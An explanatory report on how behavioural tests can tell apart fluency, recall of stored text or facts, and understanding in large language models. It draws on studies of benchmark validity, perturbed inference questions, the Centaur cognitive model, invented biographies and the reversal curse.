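# Distinguishing fluency, recall and understanding in large language models: what behavioural tests can and cannot show

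## Three ways a language model can reach the same correct answer

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time, picking each piece by how likely it is to follow what came before. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. By late 2025 the leading models scored above 90% on undergraduate examination questions in subjects from chemistry to law, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts.

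A language model may answer a question correctly because the words are a likely continuation of the question, because it stored the answer during training, or because it can apply the concept that the question is about. The answer alone does not show which of these happened. In one test from child psychology, Maxi leaves his chocolate in a blue cupboard, someone moves it to a green one while he is out, and the child being tested has to say where Maxi will look for it. A model that answers "the blue cupboard" may have kept track of what Maxi believes. But van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Large Language Models* that the same answer could come from a copy of the test in the training data, or from a surface pattern in the wording.

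The difference matters for the next question, because a stored answer doesn't help with a problem nobody has written down. In behavioural tests, which examine only a model's outputs for given inputs, researchers try to tell the explanations apart by altering the question and comparing the answers.

### How a model comes to produce an answer

Training starts from a network whose adjustable numbers, its parameters, are random. Developers feed it an enormous collection of text, often trillions of tokens, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each position the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure compares this with the token that does come next and adjusts the parameters so that the actual token gets a higher probability. Van Duijn and colleagues write the quantity that training pushes upwards as

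$$L(\mathcal{U}) = \sum_i \log P(u_i \mid u_{i-k}, \dots, u_{i-1}; \Theta)$$

Here $u_i$ is the token at position $i$, $k$ is the number of earlier tokens the model takes into account, and $\Theta$ stands for the parameters. The sum rises whenever the actual next token becomes more probable, whether or not the text is true. The token may become more probable because the phrase is common, because the passage occurred many times in the data, or because the parameters encode a rule of arithmetic that also works on new problems, and the formula does not distinguish between these causes. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, likewise conclude that an observer can learn little from the training objective about how a model fulfils it.

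A token probability is the probability that a finished model assigns to a token, or piece of text, as the next one. After "The best pet is a", the token "dog" might get 0.4 and "cat" 0.3 (the numbers are invented). The probability of an answer several tokens long is the product of its token probabilities, so three tokens at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.36. This is the probability of a specific string of text, so the same true answer phrased in two ways will usually have two different probabilities.

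Pre-training, the first stage of training, produces a base model that continues text but is not much use as an assistant. Developers then tune it, using supervised fine-tuning to train it on examples of requests with good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's outputs, and developers train it to produce more of the kind they prefer. For mathematics and programming, developers can instead reward answers that pass a program's checks.

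This last kind of reward has helped produce reasoning models, which developers train to write out intermediate steps (a "chain of thought") before the answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A system without reasoning steps answered "sugar cube" and then justified this line by line, explaining that a white cube looks dark once it is in the coffee. The reasoning system listed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared them with the clues, and chose the coffee bean.

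A language model runs through a fixed number of layers to produce each token, so a search that takes three steps on one problem and forty on another does not fit into a single token's computation. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) centres its definition of reasoning on this kind of search, in which both the choice of the next step and the decision to stop depend on what the earlier steps found. Writing the steps down helps because each one becomes part of the input for the next, so the amount of computation can grow with the problem.

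A model produces the steps in a chain of thought token by token, like any other text. The steps can be a worked solution that the model has stored, or plausible sentences that do not work towards a solution. Reasoning models produce more text that fluency, recall or understanding could explain, but they do not add a fourth explanation.

### Fluency, recall and understanding

*Fluency* is the production of well-formed, plausible text, whether or not it is true or relevant. The sugar cube is an example. Fluency can also produce right answers, most easily when the question contains a cue, a feature that predicts the right answer without bearing on why it is right. Nwadike and colleagues give an example from a test of common sense. The question says that Sammy wanted to go to where the people were and asks where he might go. The options are a race track, populated areas, the desert, an apartment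 and a roadblock. A program could pick "populated areas" just from the link between "people" and "populated", with no notion of what going somewhere involves.

*Recall* means retrieving something stored in training, either a text word for word or a fact. Word-for-word recall, which Nwadike and colleagues call memorisation, typically works only when the prompt's wording is close to the stored text, but a model can retrieve a stored fact in response to many phrasings of a question. The paper's examples include an exam question that asks for the name of the fallacy of arguing that a lack of evidence proves something (the "appeal to ignorance"). Neither a model nor a person could work out the name from the question without having met it before.

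From here on, *understanding* means the ability to use a concept or rule correctly across wordings, cases and tasks. It comes in degrees. A model might subtract clock times correctly in train timetables but go wrong when the journey crosses a time zone. In a simple example from *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (Porada, 2025), nobody can be said to understand the sentence "Robert woke up" without inferring that there is a person called Robert and that he is the one who woke up.

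Authors define these words differently. Nwadike and colleagues use "comprehension" to mean association between tokens that persists under paraphrase and involves no step-by-step search. Most of that counts as fluency or recall of facts in this report.

Understanding also depends on recall. Someone who applies the concept of an appeal to ignorance to a new argument has to remember what the concept is. Beckmann and Queloz go further and count one form of factual knowledge as a kind of understanding. On their account, a model has it when it connects an internal representation of Michael Jordan with one of basketball players, rather than just producing a probable string of words. They rank this above forming concepts and below grasping a principle that ties many facts together. The contrast a test can hope to draw is therefore between recall alone and recall combined with the ability to use what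 is recalled.

Some philosophers think understanding requires much more than correct use of language, including contact with the world. Cheryl Chen, who teaches philosophy at Harvard, says in the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* that genuine understanding requires being "embedded in the world in a way that ChatGPT is not". The classic argument behind this view is John Searle's, which van Duijn and colleagues retrace. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room, follows a rule book for manipulating Chinese symbols, and hands out fluent replies without understanding them. In a similar thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, a clever octopus taps an undersea cable between two islanders and learns to imitate one of them. It manages small talk, but when the other islander needs help against a bear, it has nothing useful to send because it has never encountered anything the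 words refer to.

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill reply that the meaning of a concept lies largely in its relations to other concepts, and that text contains such relations. People, too, have concepts of things they cannot perceive, such as justice and prime numbers. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that people can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without perceptual contact because they belong to a community with a history of using the name, and that a model trained on the community's writings may be able to do the same. In a 2022 survey of researchers in language technology, about half agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

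The other demand is a grasp of reasons. Beckmann and Queloz describe a broad tradition in the theory of knowledge that takes understanding something to mean seeing how its parts fit together and, above all, why. A pupil who always gets journey times right by rote, without knowing why sixty minutes carry over into an hour, would meet the working definition but not this one.

Behavioural tests cannot settle that dispute. Searle's man passes all of them by construction, as would a machine that stored a reply to every possible conversation. The working sense of understanding is less demanding, and its advantage is that tests can show a model lacks it. It also applies to particular answers. Beckmann and Queloz stress that memorised fragments, crude statistical shortcuts and general mechanisms coexist in a single model, so asking whether a model as a whole recalls or understands is usually the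 wrong question.

### Why a test must make the explanations disagree

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model that understands a topic gets a certain exam question right 95% of the time, and a model that has only memorised the exam gets it right 90% of the time. A correct answer then favours understanding over recall by a factor of 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. An observer who began with even odds would now put the probability of understanding at 51%, so the correct answer is very weak evidence of understanding.

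If the question is changed so that the stored answer no longer fits, understanding still produces the right answer 90% of the time, but recall does so only 20% of the time. A correct answer then favours understanding by a factor of 4.5, which raises the probability of understanding from 50% to 82%. A wrong answer favours recall by a factor of 8, because it has an 80% probability under recall and a 10% probability under understanding.

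Asking more unaltered questions is a poor substitute for asking an altered one. If the answers are independent, 28 correct answers in a row on the unaltered exam provide as much evidence as one correct answer to an altered question. Even this assumes that the rates of 95% and 90% are exactly right. If recall also succeeds 95% of the time, the factor is 1 and no number of unaltered questions will help. Errors in the assumed recall rate matter much less for the altered question, where a rate of 30% instead of 20% still leaves a factor of 3.

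The factor always compares two explanations, and one alteration seldom rules out all the alternatives. If the altered question still contains a cue that lets fluency alone produce the right answer 85% of the time, the factor against recall is still 4.5, but the factor against fluency is 0.90/0.85, which is again 1.06.

The psychologist Paul Meehl argued that a test should put any theory in "grave danger" of failing. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a kind of study that does not meet this standard. Researchers give a language model a personality questionnaire with answers from 1 to 5 and find that its average scores resemble those of people. But human averages lie near the middle of the scale, between 2.89 and 3.66 in one reference sample. The questionnaire also scores some items in reverse, so a program that ticks the same box every time lands near the middle too.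 The model's averages were therefore likely to resemble human ones whether or not it has anything like a personality.

Four kinds of change to a question are better at distinguishing fluency, recall and understanding. A small example illustrates them: *A train leaves at 14:10 and arrives at 16:45. How long is the journey?* The answer is 2 hours 35 minutes.

Deleting the departure time leaves the question with no answer. Keeping the times but turning the train into a ferry, or rephrasing the sentence, is an invariance test, because the surface details change while the method of solution stays the same. Changing one digit of the arrival time to make it 16:05 is a sensitivity test, because the right answer becomes 1 hour 55 minutes. Giving the model a timetable with a column of journey times and asking which entry is wrong is a transfer test, because it requires the same skill in a kind of task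 the model has not seen. The table shows what each explanation predicts if it alone accounts for the correct answer.

| Explanation | Needed information removed | Wording changed | Right answer changed | New kind of task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | A plausible answer all the same; better than chance only if a cue remains | The answer drifts with the wording, and stays right where the cue survives | The usual answer to questions that look like this one, now wrong | Well-formed text, right about as often as chance |
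| Recall | The stored answer, although the question no longer supports it | Word-for-word recall breaks down; recall of a fact survives | The stored answer, now wrong | Failure, unless the task merely asks for the stored item |
| Understanding | A remark that something is missing, or chance-level accuracy under a forced choice | The same right answer | The new right answer | Right answers well above chance, perhaps with more slips |

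The tests in the four columns differ in strength. Rewording a question does little to rule out recall of a fact, because a model that recalls the fact should succeed just as one that understands it would. Altering the question so that its right answer changes separates understanding from both fluency and recall, provided that the altered version is not also in the training data. A new kind of task is the most demanding test, but it is also the hardest to confirm as new, since few outsiders know what a model's training data contains.

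The kind of mistake is often more informative than the score. If the model still answers "2 hours 35 minutes" when the question no longer gives a departure time, a stored copy of the question explains the match far better than a general tendency to produce plausible durations. If it answers "1 hour 45 minutes" to the version with the 16:05 arrival, it has probably made a subtraction error, which is not the error that recall predicts.

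### Whether a test measures what its name says

Tests of language models have names such as "reasoning" or "language understanding", but may not measure what those names describe. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines a test's construct validity as the degree to which its score provides evidence for claims about what it is meant to capture. The term comes from psychology, where a *construct* is a quantity, such as intelligence, that nobody can measure directly. For the paper, 29 experts reviewed 445 published benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions for comparing models. Only 53.4% of the articles presenting these benchmarks offered evidence that the benchmark was valid. Most articles defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of the notions they defined were contested.

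Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, as their worked example. Its creators presented it as a way to probe informal reasoning, but solving the problems also takes reading comprehension and arithmetic, so a low score may come from a weakness in any of the three. Bean and colleagues judge it a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school mathematics problems, but are more cautious about treating the score as a measure of logical reasoning in general.

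One way to check a test's validity is to compare it with other tests, an approach that goes back to Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl in 1955. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies this to models: scores on several tests of mathematical reasoning should rise and fall together (convergent validity), and the pattern of correlations should distinguish that ability from others (discriminant validity). Benchmarks do not always meet these standards. Porada found that different tests of whether a system can tell which expressions in a text refer to the same person or thing ranked the same models differently. Even agreement between benchmarks is weak evidence by itself. Sühr and colleagues observe that scores on many benchmarks may move together only because larger models trained on more text do better at everything.

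In the review by Bean and colleagues, 38.2% of benchmarks reused earlier datasets or exams made for people. A model's result on a bar exam can't be assumed to mean what a law graduate's would, because such exams are validated on people. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) describes the usual procedure, in which the makers try a test on a sample of its intended population and check both that the results are consistent and that they reflect the intended trait. None of these samples included a language model. Sühr and colleagues compare giving such tests to models to strapping a heart rate monitor to a robot arm, which has no heartbeat even though the monitor may display a number. They argue that comparing people with models would require measurement invariance, meaning that test takers with the same level of the trait have the same distribution of scores whichever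 group they belong to.

The mismatch between human exams and language models has several causes. An examiner can test a person with a handful of questions because people tend to misunderstand a subject in familiar ways. Human exams rarely repeat a question in different words because phrasing seldom affects people's answers much, but models are sensitive to it. The AIME, an American mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, and Bean and colleagues warn that success on it does not predict success with larger numbers. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) objects that a model has had access to more practice material and past papers than a person could memorise. The training text also contains psychological tests and descriptions of how people answer them, so *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model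 of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) treats extrapolation from that text as the first rival explanation to exclude. It accepts a score as evidence of an ability only once each rival explanation has been excluded by its own indicator.

Exam scores still have some value. Sühr and colleagues accept the computer scientist Moritz Hardt's argument that benchmarks are good at ranking models that have had the same training data, even where the score itself measures nothing in particular. The mismatch can also hide an ability. Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, its expression on one occasion under particular constraints. A child may fail the test about Maxi because she did not follow the question, and a base model may fail it because it cannot reply in the required format. Van Duijn and colleagues note that the probabilities the model assigns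 to the alternative completions may still show its competence.

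## Fluent answers without the information they need

Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues distinguish formal competence, which is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, from functional competence, which is the ability to use the language to think and act. Functional competence draws on reasoning, factual knowledge and a sense of what other people intend. Part of their evidence comes from neuroscience, which has found that people who have lost most of their language after a stroke can often still do arithmetic or play chess. A language model might have the opposite profile, with excellent grammar but little functional competence.

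Researchers can test formal competence almost on its own with pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical point, such as *The keys to the cabinet are on the table* and *The keys to the cabinet is on the table*. The model passes if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. Random guessing would pass about half the pairs. Since the two sentences share every word but one, sentence length and rare vocabulary hardly affect the comparison. A program that matches the verb to the nearest noun would fail this example, because "cabinet" is singular. The test doesn't depend on where the keys really are, so a model could pass every pair and still answer every question about keys wrongly.

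Researchers can test whether an answer reflects anything beyond fluency by setting a task whose correct answer is implausible as text, asking a question that has no true answer, or removing the part of the input needed to answer correctly.

### Likely and unlikely answers

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "dog" becomes "qbt". Decoding takes the same steps whatever the message is, so a system that only applied the rule would do equally well on sensible and odd messages. R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues tested this on GPT-4 in their 2023 paper *Embers of Autoregression*. The model correctly decoded 51% of messages that were likely sequences of words and 13% of those that were unlikely.

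A preference for likely text can lead a model to the wrong answer when it has only partly worked out a rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the encoded letters favour the correct decoding over a wrong one by 20 to 1, but the wrong one is 50 times likelier as English. The combined odds for the correct decoding are 20 to 50, so a model that picks in proportion to them chooses the wrong one about 71% of the time. If the correct decoding were instead 50 times likelier as English, the odds in its favour would be 1,000 to 1.

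GPT-4 must have applied the rule some of the time to reach 13%, because a program that merely produced plausible English would almost never output an implausible message. The gap between the two rates is evidence that fluency helped, but not that fluency alone accounts for the correct answers.

McCoy and colleagues repeated their tests in 2024 on o1, an early reasoning model. It did much better than its predecessors but was still more accurate when the right answer was a likely string. Neither result gives a rate for 2026 models.

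### Questions without a true answer

In 2022 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described asking GPT-3 when the Golden Gate Bridge had been transported across Egypt for the second time. GPT-3 answered October 2016. A question that asks for a date is usually followed by one, but a model that understood this question should have objected that the bridge has never been moved across Egypt.

When a model objects to a false premise, what the objection shows depends on the kind of error. A model can object to a question about the capital of an invented country if its developers have trained it to express doubt about unfamiliar names. It doesn't need to know any geography to do this, so the question mostly tests recall and its limits. Other false premises contradict the question's own figures, such as "If a train leaves at 14:10 and takes 2 hours 35 minutes, why does it arrive after 17:00?"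 To object to that, a model has to add the journey time to the departure time, which gives 16:45.

Both versions need control questions with true premises, and the first also needs questions about real but obscure things. Without these controls, a model that objected to every question would get full marks. An invented answer, even a confident one, does not prove that the model could not have spotted the problem. Developers train assistants to be helpful, and a model may go along with a premise that it would reject if asked about it directly. Testers can check for this by asking about the premise separately, for example, "Does this train arrive after 17:00?"

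### Deleting words from the question

The most heavily studied version of the third procedure uses natural language inference, a task in which a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and has to say whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "The committee postponed the vote until Friday" and "The vote never moved" contradict each other. Without their nouns, the sentences become "The postponed the until" and "The never moved". A reader can no longer tell what was postponed or what never moved, but the word "never" remains, and in some collections of these questions negation is a strong sign of a contradiction.

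Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, gave such damaged questions to eight large language models and also tested older, smaller models they had trained specifically on the task. Most of their comparisons involve two collections, MNLI and ANLI. For MNLI, paid annotators wrote a hypothesis for each premise and each label. ANLI's annotators had to write hypotheses that would fool a strong model, which left fewer cues.

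Raw scores on the two are hard to compare because the models start from different levels, so the paper reports the share of above-chance performance that survives:

$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{s_{\text{pert}} - c}{s_{\text{clean}} - c}$$

Here $s_{\text{clean}}$ is the score on intact questions, $s_{\text{pert}}$ is the score on damaged ones, and $c$ is the score expected from guessing, which is 33.3% with three labels. OLMo 3 32B, a model with public training data, scored 90.8% on intact MNLI questions and 73.3% on questions without nouns. Its margin above chance fell from 57.5 points to 40.0, so $R$ is 70.

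When the nouns were removed, all the systems that answered directly, without writing out reasoning first, kept between 36% and 72% of their above-chance performance on MNLI, but only between 14% and 29% on ANLI. Size made little difference. A version of OLMo 3 with 7 billion parameters kept 68% on MNLI, almost the same as the one with 32 billion. Grok 4.7, a reasoning model, had a much smaller gap between the two tasks, keeping 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI. But this is only one model, tested on 400 questions per task and scored more crudely than most of the others, which is too little evidence to conclude that reasoning models in general have a smaller gap.

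Damaged questions can also make a model look worse than it is. When nouns were removed from MNLI questions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87% of them, and by raw accuracy it kept only 22% of its above-chance performance. The paper corrects for this by subtracting from each label's score the average that the label received across all questions. This removes any constant preference for one label and tests whether the model scores a label higher on the questions where that label is correct. With this correction, DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept 49%. Raw accuracy can therefore fall to chance because a model favours one label, even though its scores still carry information about the correct answer.

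### Surviving cues or remembered questions

MNLI is old and widely copied, so a model might answer a damaged question correctly because it recognises the original. In that case, damage should reduce accuracy less on questions whose text is in the training data than on the rest. If the model is instead using cues in the hypothesis, damage should reduce accuracy less on questions that can be answered from the hypothesis alone, and this advantage should disappear once the cues are deleted too.

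Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched a public collection of text used to train OLMo models for the questions' premises, counting a premise as found if a run of 13 tokens from it appeared there. They found premises for about 72% of questions in the first round of ANLI but only 21% in MNLI, the opposite of what we would expect if familiar text made MNLI easy. Questions whose premises were found held up no better than the others. Only 7 of 80 comparisons showed a reliable difference, and not all in the same direction. The search would have missed paraphrased copies, and it covered the data for OLMo 2, not the newer OLMo 3. The results count against memorisation as the main explanation but do not rule it out for any particular model.

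To find questions with cues, they trained a simple program on single words and pairs of neighbouring words from the hypotheses alone. It labelled 54.3% of MNLI questions correctly without seeing a premise. For the three models that had held up best on MNLI, deleting the nouns reduced accuracy less on the questions this program got right. OLMo 3 32B's accuracy fell 7.5 points less on them than on the remaining questions. When the researchers kept only nouns and verbs, which removed "not", "no", "never" and other small words, the three models' accuracy fell 2.3 to 4.4 points more on those same questions than on the rest. Memorisation does not obviously explain this reversal. The models queried through a hosting service did not show the pattern consistently on MNLI, and their training data are unknown, so the old questions could not show whether those models relied on cues or memorisation.

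To create new questions, the researchers took premises from Wikipedia pages written after 1 September 2026 and had two other language models write hypotheses for them. The models wrote some hypotheses using MNLI's instructions to its annotators and examples from MNLI, and others using instructions that ruled out the best-known cues. Volunteers labelled the questions without seeing the intended answers, and the researchers kept the ones on which everyone agreed: 168 in MNLI's style, 148 without cues and 52 pairs of sentences from successive versions of the same article. Negation words appeared in 39% of the contradictions in MNLI's style and in none of the cue-free ones.

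With the nouns removed, all eight models kept more of their performance on the questions in MNLI's style (50% to 75%) than on the cue-free ones (37% to 57%). With only nouns and verbs left, all seven models that took this version of the test kept more on the cue-free questions (62% to 74%) than on those in MNLI's style (42% to 59%). Cues in the small words explain both results, but recall can't, because no model could have memorised these questions.

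This evidence has some weaknesses. A single volunteer labelled most of the questions, none of the volunteers was a native speaker of English, and the cue-free hypotheses were longer than those with cues. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the gap without nouns was only 53% against 49%. The eight models also answered the same few hundred questions, so their results are not eight independent confirmations. But length alone would not obviously explain why the advantage reverses when a different class of words is removed.

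### Answering without the passage

A model can also keep its score when the evidence is removed because it already knows the answer. BioASQ pairs biomedical questions with passages from the research literature that contain the evidence. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took its 1,519 yes/no questions and removed the passages. They measured how well the models' scores ranked questions with the answer "yes" above those with the answer "no", where chance is 50%. Without the passages, five models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance. On MNLI, the same models kept 26% to 51% when they saw only the hypothesis.

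Cues in the questions do not seem to explain the scores without the passages. A simple program that saw only the questions got 64.5% right on recent test sets, slightly below the 64.9% it would have got by always giving the more common answer. The models are probably drawing on biomedical knowledge. That knowledge may be good, and a doctor might also do well on these questions without consulting a journal. But a high score on BioASQ is poor evidence that a model has read the passages, so any test of reading should also report the score without the text.

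A gentler test keeps the passage but makes it harder to read. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (da Silva and Eicher, 2026) asked five models the same questions about passages in English, Portuguese or one of 16 other languages, always requiring answers in English. A model answering purely from memory should do no worse when the passage is in Swahili. Across the 16 languages, the average score was about 17% lower than in English, and the gap was slightly larger for articles published after the models' training data ended. The models were therefore getting some information from the passage. The remaining 83% of the English score could come from reading the translation or from already knowing the answer.

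### The dispute over Centaur

Marcel Binz and colleagues published Centaur in *Nature* in July 2025, claiming it could predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words. They built it by further training Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available language model, on a dataset called Psych-101. According to Helmholtz Munich's *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*, the dataset contains more than ten million decisions by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. Each record is a written account of one person's session, giving the instructions and then what the person saw, chose and received on each trial. Centaur's task is to predict the next choice, and a prediction is correct if it matches what the person did, even if that was a mistake.

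Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than cognitive models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments. It may have used information about the tasks, or only patterns in the sequence of choices. People repeat and alternate their choices in fairly regular ways, so earlier choices alone carry a good deal of information about the next one. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, a preprint by Xie and Zhu, reported that Centaur could outperform the specialised models on some tasks even without a task description, and that it did worse than those models on other tasks when it was not given the history of choices.

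Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, which *National Science Open* put online in December 2025, went further on the four tasks that Centaur had predicted best. In one of them, participants decide whether to plant trees in two gardens and learn which kinds of tree do well in each. Liu and Ding altered the input in three ways:

| Condition | What Centaur received | Result against the specialised models |
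|---|---|---|
| Instruction free | The trial-by-trial account without the instructions | Better on all four tasks |
| Misleading instruction | The account, with an order to output "J" at every choice | Better on all four tasks |
| Context free | Only the participant's earlier choices | Better on two of the four tasks |

In every comparison, the intact input still gave significantly better predictions than the altered one. Liu and Ding accept that Centaur is sensitive to context but suggest that the intact input may have helped partly because it resembled the training data. They conclude that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

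The three conditions do not support that conclusion equally well. With the instructions removed, the account still describes the trees, the choices and the points, so an attentive person could work out the game from it. The misleading instruction was meant to rule this out, but Centaur is meant to predict what a participant will do, and the account shows the participant following some other rule. A reader who understood every word might well predict that the participant would keep ignoring the instruction. The context-free condition is the strongest of the three because it leaves only a list of key presses, with no trees or points. In that condition, Centaur beat the specialised models on only two tasks.

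Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2026) make a related point about Centaur in *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality*. They imagine an infallible demon that compares experiments by what the agent has to do in each. For a human participant, choosing between slot machines and sorting shapes are different tasks. Centaur does the same task in both, reading the beginning of a story about someone in an experiment and predicting how it continues. The demon would therefore find no difference between any two of the 160 experiments. Orr and colleagues use this argument against the claim that Centaur is a step towards a general theory of the mind. The argument also weakens the misleading-instruction test, because finishing a story well does not require following instructions that appear in it.

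Oh and Gobet (2026) provide the best evidence on the other side in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*. They trained fourteen smaller models of their own on Psych-101, divided the input into instructions, stimuli, feedback and past choices, and removed these in stages across roughly thirty experiments. Removing the instructions had little effect. But when they kept the layout of every trial and replaced the details of what the participant saw and received with generic wording, this eliminated 75.7% of what the models had learned and pushed them below chance. A model that relied only on past choices, or on the layout of the sentences, should have performed just as well after this change. Reordering the trials made a difference in a task where each trial depended on earlier responses, but not in one where the trials were independent.

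The two findings conflict less than they appear to. Liu and Ding chose the four tasks on which Centaur did best, and past choices may be unusually informative in those tasks. Oh and Gobet covered many more experiments but did not test Centaur itself. Given their results, models trained this way are unlikely to rely on choice history in general, but they may do so on particular tasks. Oh and Gobet also agree with Liu and Ding that the instructions contribute little.

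Centaur does worse when it has to produce behaviour without a person's choices to follow. According to *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), it failed to reproduce some of the patterns that experiments were designed to reveal, such as people switching their choice a few trials after the better option changes. A specialised model outperformed it on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in Centaur's training data.

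Binz and colleagues had not replied to questions about Liu and Ding's findings when Live Science published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who took no part in either study, told Live Science that four tasks do not refute the wider programme but are enough "to shift the burden of proof".

### Cues that suffice and cues that a model used

Performance above chance on a damaged question shows that the remaining cues are enough for that performance, but not that the model used only those cues on the whole question. OLMo 3 32B got 90.8% of intact MNLI questions right and 73.3% with the nouns deleted. If the deletion only removed information, the model needed the nouns for at least 17.5 of its 90.8 points. The nouns may have contributed to all 90.8, since a model can draw a full inference on a question that it could also have guessed. All eight models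 scored between 93% and 98% on the intact cue-free questions, so they were clearly able to draw such inferences.

Xie, who had co-written the first critique of Centaur, later showed that a model can predict choices well without the information those choices were based on. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (Xie, 2026) used artificial participants whose decision rule was known exactly. They chose repeatedly among four slot machines with drifting payouts, and in one condition their choices depended on past rewards, apart from a little randomness. Xie trained a version of Llama to predict the choices without giving it the rewards. It assigned the actual choice a typical probability of about 62%, compared with 68% for a version that was given the rewards and 25% for guessing. Past choices were enough for good predictions because the rewards had shaped those choices.

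Xie also gave the version trained with rewards another participant's rewards. The typical probability it assigned to the actual choice fell from 68% to 56%, while the true decision rule's fell from 70% to 9% with the same wrong rewards. The model's small drop would have suggested that the participants cared little about rewards, when they responded to almost nothing else. Centaur's success with bare key presses could be misread in the same way, because people's earlier choices also contain some information about the trees and points that led to them.

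## Detecting recalled text and recalled facts

Deleting words from a question is a good way to find cues, but it is unreliable for detecting recall because a model that has stored a text may need only a fragment of it to produce the rest. Researchers who suspect recall look for traces of the text in the model's output, token probabilities or training data.

The word "memory" is used for three different abilities. A model trained on the sentence "Abraham Lincoln was born in Hodgenville" may be able to complete it from its opening words, answer the question "Which city was Abraham Lincoln born in?", or use the fact to work out something the sentence doesn't state, such as whether Lincoln came from the same state as his wife. A model can have one of these abilities without the others. Experiments with invented facts show this most clearly, because the researchers know exactly what information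 about those facts was in the model's training text.

### Biographies of people who do not exist

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) made up 100,000 people and gave each a birth date, a birthplace, a university, a field of study, an employer and a place of work. They generated a six-sentence biography for each person, choosing each sentence from about 50 patterns, and trained a small model from scratch on only these biographies. After 540 passes through the data, the model correctly predicted the first token of each fact more than 99% of the time.

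They then fine-tuned the model on questions and answers about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested it on the other half. The model had learned the question format and memorised the relevant biographies, but it answered only 9.7% of the new questions correctly. It did best on birth dates (33% correct), which always came straight after the name in the biographies. A model more than five times larger, trained for 1,350 passes, also failed.

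More varied training text made a large difference:

| Training text | New questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One biography per person, facts in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| Five wordings per person, facts in a fixed order | 41% |
| One wording per person, sentences shuffled five times | 70% |
| Five wordings per person, sentences shuffled | 96.6% |
| One biography per person, with questions about half the people mixed in from the start | 86.6% |

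To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads facts from the model's internal activations. In the model that had seen one biography per person, the probe could not read the employer from the activations at the person's name. It succeeded only just before the text mentioned the employer. The model had apparently learned to predict the employer from all the earlier details together, and a question that gives only the name lacks those details. In the model trained on varied and shuffled biographies, the probe could read nearly all six facts at the name.

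These models are tiny and their training data is unusually regular, although Allen-Zhu and Li report similar results with a billion parameters and 20 million people. Real training text also describes famous people in many different ways, and in a further experiment, including varied biographies of some people improved the answers about others who had only one. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), which adapts the same dataset, also treats variation in the text as crucial for knowledge that goes beyond memorisation. The gap between recalling a text and recalling the facts in it is therefore probably widest for obscure facts that appear in only one form. A model's failure to answer a question about such a fact is weak evidence that the passage stating it was missing from the training data.

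### The reversal curse

In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often could not produce A when given B. They called this the reversal curse. In one of their invented examples, a model trained on the statement that Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time* can't give her name when asked who directed it.

"B is A" does not always follow from "A is B". For example, a model that learns that spaniels are dogs should not conclude that dogs are spaniels. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore defines the test using a relation and its valid inverse, such as "is the parent of" and "is the child of".

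Ordinary training still produces the problem. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) taught models many facts in both directions and some in only one, then tested the missing direction. Models trained to predict the next token scored close to 0% on all four sets of facts. These models included Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google.

Scores rose when the researchers hid parts of each sentence and trained the models to restore them, so that a model sometimes had to predict A from B. On the fictional celebrities, a version of Gemma reached 45%, and BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions, reached 86.4%. Accuracy fell to 0% when the training never hid A. Internal measurements suggested that even the successful models stored the two directions as separate entries, though the measurements could have missed a complicated link between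 them.

A model that fails a reversal test may still have learned the relation. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, trained small models on invented families. For some families, the text stated that A was the father of B but never that B was the son of A. When asked who the son of A was, the best models were right more than 95% of the time. This question reverses the relation but keeps the names in the same order, A before B. Accuracy dropped substantially when the order of the names was reversed too, and training on text in both orders reduced this drop.

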